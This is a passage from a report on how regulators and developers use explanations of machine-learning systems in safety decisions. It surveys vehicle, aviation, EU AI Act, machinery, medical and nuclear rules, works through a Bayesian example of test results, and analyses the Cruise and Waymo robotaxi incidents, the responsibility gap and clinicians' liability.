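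These duties require evidence about the whole driving system but include no separate duty to explain the model. The rules do not cover systems that only assist a driver, so they would not apply to SMIRK or to the Ford cars in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM gives roughly one month after adoption, while a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects January 2027. The later date is more plausible for countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement, because they normally have six months to object to a new regulation. Those countries will recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. A vote in favour commits a country to consider the rules in its own rulemaking,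 but does not make them law.

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and no federal agency approves a driving system before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies largely on information about vehicles already in use. Under an order it issued in 2021 and relaxed in June 2025, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, the most serious within five days. The company must describe what happened but does not have to explain why the software acted as it did. NHTSA can demand more information if it investigates a possible defect. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme in which outside assessors would review companies' safety cases.

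States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and their rules differ widely. California requires permits for testing and for public use. It also requires a car with automated driving to store the system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. This data could help explain why the system missed a pedestrian, but the rule does not require the car to store a copy of the software, which investigators would have to rerun.

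### The EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The EU AI Act applies across many sectors and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Three of its articles are directly relevant to explanations:

- Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Companies must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
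- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

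Because of the words "where applicable", Article 13 requires a developer to describe any explanation features a system has, but not to explain every output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions that affect them, in uses such as hiring and credit. That right excludes safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the electricity supply.

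Most of the Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. It amends the laws for those sectors so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under them. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Articles 12 to 14 will therefore affect aircraft developers through aviation rules, and only once those rules are final.

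The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The original deadlines were August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as those in critical infrastructure, and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, and in spring 2026 the Parliament and the Council supported moving these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Developers should check the current legal text for the date that applies to their product.

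The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has a more specific recording duty for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. These systems must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and the data must be kept for a year. A separate log of safety-software versions must cover five years. From these records, investigators could learn what the safety software decided and which version was running.

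A manufacturer could argue that the duty does not cover a network that stays fixed after training, because such a network is not self-evolving. If a warehouse robot has a neural network for planning and a separate safety system, the duty would apply to the software that stops the robot and not to the planning network, even if an investigator wanted to know why the robot took an odd route. The records exist only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the regulation, and this provision gives an injured worker no right to see them.

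### Medical devices and nuclear power

In the United States, whether software is legally a medical device can depend on how well its recommendations are explained. Software that gives recommendations to clinicians can fall outside the definition if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so an image-based tumour detector remains a device however well its output is explained. The rule depends on clinicians catching errors when they can check the basis for a recommendation, and developers should test whether they do.

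US law also lets manufacturers get advance approval for specified changes to a device. They must submit a plan stating what may change and how they will test it. This suits models that need frequent retraining, but testing only accuracy could miss a change in what the model relies on.

Nuclear regulation differs in that Britain makes a safety case a condition of a site's licence. For computer-based safety systems, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects evidence that the developers followed excellent engineering practice and an independent examination of the finished system. A neural network would be difficult to justify on both counts. In 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI, but these are guidance and do not replace each country's licensing rules.

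### The rules compared

The table shows the main thing each rule requires someone to explain or document. "Guidance" means a company can propose another way to satisfy the regulator.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main audience | Object explained | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, which EASA can make binding for a project | Users, engineers, certifiers, investigators | The model, its outputs and its operation | Learning-assurance records, explanations, recorded data |
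| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Aviation authorities and users | AI that assists or cooperates with people | Evidence on assurance, human factors and ethics |
| EASA concept paper, draft Issue 03 | Draft guidance | As Issue 02, plus remote supervisors | Also reinforcement learning and advanced automation | As Issue 02, with additions for the new techniques |
| FAA issue papers | Agreed for each project | FAA certification staff | The model's design, data and measured behaviour | Tests and analysis of the finished model |
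| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with important rules unfinished | Secretary of State, inspectors | Driving behaviour and incidents | Details still to come; the draft principles concern driving behaviour |
| UN automated driving rules | Adopted, expected in force from January 2027 | Vehicle approval authorities | The whole driving system | Audits, tests, monitoring and stored data |
| US federal crash reporting | Binding order | NHTSA | Crashes | Company reports |
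| California vehicle law | Binding | State officials, investigators | The moments before a crash | At least 30 seconds of sensor data |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties applying in stages | Organisations using the system, overseers, authorities | Capabilities, limits and outputs | Instructions, technical documentation and logs |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | National authorities | Decisions of safety software | Decision data kept for one year, version logs for five |
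| US exemption for clinical software | Binding | Clinicians | The basis for a recommendation | Information that lets a clinician check it |
| British nuclear site licence | Binding | Office for Nuclear Regulation | The plant and its safety systems | A safety case, including independent examination |

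## How explanations change safety decisions

After a company provides its evidence, someone has to decide what to do about the system. An explanation matters to that decision only if a different explanation could have changed it.

### Who decides, and what they need to know

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What they need to know | Who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | A regulator, with an assessor's advice | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk of faults that tests missed | The developer for the system and its evidence, the regulator for accepting them |
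| Narrow the operating domain | The developer, or a regulator as a condition of approval | Which conditions cause the failures, and whether the system can recognise them | The developer for the limits, the operating company for keeping to them |
| Require a runtime monitor | A regulator or the developer's safety managers | Whether the monitor detects the fault in time, and whether the same conditions would defeat it | The developer for the monitor, the operating company for responding to alarms |
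| Accept a model update | The developer's safety managers, and a regulator for some changes | What changed, what the new version relies on and what it newly gets wrong | Whoever approved the release |
| Suspend | A regulator or the operating company | Whether the danger is serious and likely to recur | Whoever imposes the suspension or delays it |
| Recall | In the US, usually the manufacturer | The cause, the affected versions and whether the remedy removes the cause | The manufacturer |

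Suspending a system is the safety decision that needs the least explanation. If driverless cars keep entering roadworks, a regulator can stop them before anyone knows why. An explanation matters more for lifting the suspension, because without one there is little reason to expect that the fault has gone.

Developers need to know the cause of a failure fairly precisely to narrow the operating domain to avoid it. If a pedestrian detector depends on shadows, for example, restricting the car to daytime would not help on cloudy days. Restricting it to sunshine might, provided the car could detect when the sky clouded over.

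Approval depends on the whole safety case. Rules that California approved in April 2026 require a structured safety case and 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before a company can get a permit for light driverless vehicles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). That distance is far too short to show that fatal crashes are rare, so the company must rely mostly on the argument in its safety case to show this.

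### When a test result should change a decision

Suppose that 10% of models like the one under review rely on a dangerous false cue. Reviewers study explanations of each model and either raise an alarm or report a clean result. With a weak test, they catch 40% of the faulty models and wrongly flag 20% of the sound ones. With a strong test, they catch 90% of the faulty models and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones.

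Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. The weak test flags 40 faulty models and 180 sound ones, so only 40 of its 220 alarms are right. It passes 60 faulty models and 720 sound ones. In general, if p is the chance of a fault before the test, s the share of faulty models it catches and f the share of sound models it wrongly flags, then:

chance of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

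chance of a fault after an alarm = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

| Test | Chance of a fault before the test | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 7.7% | 18% |
| Strong | 10% | 1.2% | 67% |

Whether these changes matter depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers approving a faulty model 19 times as bad as refusing a sound one. If p is the chance of a fault, approval makes sense only when 19p is less than 1 − p, so p must be below 5%. Without a test, the regulator should refuse. The weak test cannot change that decision, because even a clean result leaves a 7.7% chance of a fault. A clean result from the strong test leaves a 1.2% chance, so the regulator should approve.

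If approving a faulty model were only six times as bad as refusing a sound one, the limit on the acceptable chance of a fault would be about 14%. The regulator would approve the model if no test were run, and an alarm from either test would justify refusing it. The weak test would then be worth using, although most of the models it stopped would be sound. Someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad would set the limit at 50% and should refuse the model only after an alarm from the strong test.

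The regulator also has options other than approval and refusal. An 18% chance of a fault after an alarm may not justify refusing a useful system, but it easily justifies spending a day removing the shadows from the test images and running the detector again. A precaution that takes little time or money is worth taking at a much lower probability of a fault than one that takes a lot.

Developers might offer several weak tests instead of a strong one. About eight clean results from the weak test would lower the risk as much as one from the strong test, but only if the tests' errors were independent. Eight similar heat maps would probably share weaknesses and so lower the risk much less.

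The starting probability matters too, and it is the hardest number to justify. Planted faults can show how often a test catches them, but the 10% has to come from experience with similar models. After a suspicious accident, the starting probability might rise to 50%. A clean result from the strong test would then leave a 9.5% chance of a fault, almost the 10% the regulator started with before approval. A result good enough to approve a new system may therefore not be good enough to lift a suspension.

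### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

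A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first, knocking her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over with the woman still underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped again because one of its wheels was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

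Exponent's findings explain much of the mistake. The woman was so close to the car that its body largely hid her from the lidar, so the software had poor information about her position. A side camera showed her legs until the car finally stopped, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car also had a location error and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

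Engineers could use these findings to improve how the car classifies collisions, but Koopman suggests relying less on correct classification by having the car wait briefly after a collision while remote staff assess the scene. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman thinks Cruise may have designed it to move so soon because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic.

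Quinn Emanuel emphasised that the accident would not have happened without the human driver of the other car. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Earlier, while she was crossing its lane on foot, it had more than doubled its speed because a learned component predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The paths it predicted for her and the other car were also consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other. An explanation that starts with the other driver gives no reason to change how the robotaxi behaves before an impact, whereas Koopman's account gives several.

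### What Cruise told officials

By the time Cruise met regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the driverless permits, maintains that Cruise did not disclose the dragging and that the department learned of it from another agency.

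Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video for regulators, but connection problems interfered and its staff did not mention the dragging aloud, as ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports. The company also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to NHTSA. The video it showed to journalists ended at the moment of impact.

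The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise said the failure to disclose was part of the reason. The company then recalled 950 vehicles and included the dragging in its next report to NHTSA. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise later cut 24% of its workforce. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Koopman argues that the poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations.

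The technical failure and the company's lack of candour need different remedies. New software can stop a car from pulling over with someone underneath, but it cannot ensure that the company reports the next incident fully. Even a perfect explanation of the collision software would not have helped a DMV official who did not know that the car had dragged the woman. The official would have thought that the robotaxi had only braked hard for a woman whom another driver had thrown in front of it, and would have seen little reason to suspend a permit.

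Whether a company leaves out information deliberately or carelessly matters for punishment, but officials are missing the same information either way. They should ask for the complete recording and log before hearing the company's summary, and make sure they have seen the whole event.

### Two Waymo remedies that did not hold

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has twice based a recall on a specific explanation. The first recall concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction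 to the bus, and the car drove on.

Waymo changed the software so that waiting for the bus took priority, and updated every affected car by 17 November. The feature and the new predictions might each have passed their own tests, but together they produced a dangerous result, so developers need to examine the whole system after updating one component.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy date. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA is also looking for the causes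 of the later incidents.

Waymo's explanation may still be right about the effect of the August release, but other causes could produce the same behaviour. A regulator should therefore ask how many of the known incidents an explanation accounts for and what pattern would show that it is incomplete.

In the second case, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, according to the July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo concluded that the cars had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

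These causes need different repairs. Better recognition does not help a car that detects the cones but gives something else higher priority. Waymo changed both the recognition and the priorities, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

But the problem came back, and eleven Waymo cars have entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 11 November the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California freeways, noting that the latest incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway operations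 in its other markets and filed another recall on 19 November. It was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

An explanation can shape a remedy, as it did with the May restriction, but the remedy then needs its own test, as the November ban shows. Before lifting the ban, the DMV could ask Waymo to explain why the June changes failed and to drive a car through staged construction zones that its engineers had not seen. A person behind the wheel could take over if the car made a mistake.

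### The responsibility gap

Blaming people for harm usually seems fair only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. Suppose a detector misses a child because it learned to rely on shadows. The driver could not have known this, the developers did not choose it, and blaming a network makes no sense. Philosophers call a case like this, where serious harm has occurred and nobody seems to deserve the blame, a responsibility gap.

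One reply is that people made the decisions that led to the harm. McDermid and colleagues hold that people are answerable for the decisions they make during development. The developers chose the images and decided how thoroughly to look for false cues, although they did not choose the shadows. Someone then decided to release a detector that nobody could fully explain. These people can be asked for their reasons, even if the reasons turn out to be good and nobody deserves blame.

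An apparent gap in accountability is sometimes only a lack of records. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission from Cruise's first NHTSA report to a paralegal who had little oversight. But Koopman points to messages in which a senior lawyer and the communications director approved a draft that left out the dragging of a pedestrian. Without those messages, the paralegal might have seemed solely responsible.

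A gap in responsibility can remain if the developers followed good practice and still missed the fault. The law can make a company pay for harm without finding anyone at fault, which helps the victim but leaves nobody to blame. That may be the right result, since some accidents have no culprit. Still, a named person should accept the remaining risk before release. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation. In California, rules that took effect in July 2026 let police send notices of noncompliance to the company that operates a driverless car, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

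### Clinicians as liability sinks

Another danger is that the nearest person gets all the blame. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare a clinician who absorbs blame to a heat sink, which absorbs heat from a machine. In the usual design, an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Under guidance for the health service in England, a professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Yet the clinician may not know, for example, that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

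Lawton and colleagues explain why a patient in England or Wales would probably sue over the clinician's decision instead of the software. To win a product liability claim, the patient must identify and prove a defect, which can be very expensive for an opaque model. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Negligence by the clinician is easier to prove. The hospital usually pays, but only after the clinician is found to be at fault. The clinician can seek a contribution from the software company, though the contract may rule this out.

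In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. That was too late for the driver to take over safely, but in Britain the driver would probably still be liable. The operator in the Tempe crash had more time, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people do badly.

Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, warns that clinicians could be accused of negligence for rejecting a good AI recommendation as well as for following a bad one, according to Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck*. Explanations might add to this risk, because a lawyer could argue that a heat map gave the clinician the means to spot the AI's error, even if the map misrepresented how the AI reached its recommendation.

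A speaker quoted in The Hospitalist argues that clinicians need to understand how AI works and remain liable for a bad decision even if AI is driving it. This is reasonable because the clinician can examine the patient and notice what the software's data leave out. A clinician with no responsibility for the result might also stop checking the software's output.

It is fair to hold clinicians responsible for errors that a competent colleague would have caught with the same information and time. But if clinicians in a trial accept eight out of every ten wrong recommendations, it is hard to call one clinician careless for accepting another.

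Lawton and colleagues propose changing the design of AI systems as well as the law. Instead of recommending insulin, a system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and leave the clinician and patient to discuss the options. The clinician would still be liable for the decision, but would have a real part in making it. They also discuss insurance schemes in which clinicians and software companies share the risk. Lawton, who leads work on clinical AI at a hospital trust, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink". The paper relies on legal analysis and doesn't count court decisions, so it is unclear how often clinicians have been held liable for an AI's mistakes.

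### Independence, expertise and access

Regulators cannot rely on an explanation if the only people able to check it work for the developer. Cruise chose and paid for both outside reviews of its crash. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. Its lawyers interviewed employees and contractors but not DMV staff, and the published version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The reports were still useful, and Quinn Emanuel severely criticised Cruise's leaders, but an official deciding between two accounts of a meeting would need to hear from both sides.

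Independence is of limited use without access. What an assessor can check depends on what the developer provides:

| Access | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| The developer's report | Whether the reasoning holds, assuming the results are correct |
| The ability to run the model | Whether outputs change when shadows or other cues disappear |
| The model's weights | Whether heat maps change when the weights are random, and which internal features matter |
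| Training data and records | Which groups or conditions are missing, and which examples influenced an error |
| Incident logs, recordings and staff | Whether the developer's account of an accident is complete |

Developers who worry about trade secrets or patients' privacy can keep the model and data on their own computers, as long as the assessor chooses the tests and sees all the results. The assessor should also keep some test images secret from the developers.

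Few people can do all the work of assessing a machine-learning component. EASA suggests that aviation authorities form groups with expertise in safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors, and hold informal technical talks with developers early. These talks can prevent wasted effort, but assessors who helped design the evidence may be reluctant to reject it later. An authority with enough staff could have one person advise the developer and another judge the result.

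Regulators also need information from sources other than the developer. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report about a single Waymo car, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The Austin school district then supplied evidence that the remedy might not have worked. The journalists and the district could give the regulator a reason to ask about the software without knowing how it made its predictions.
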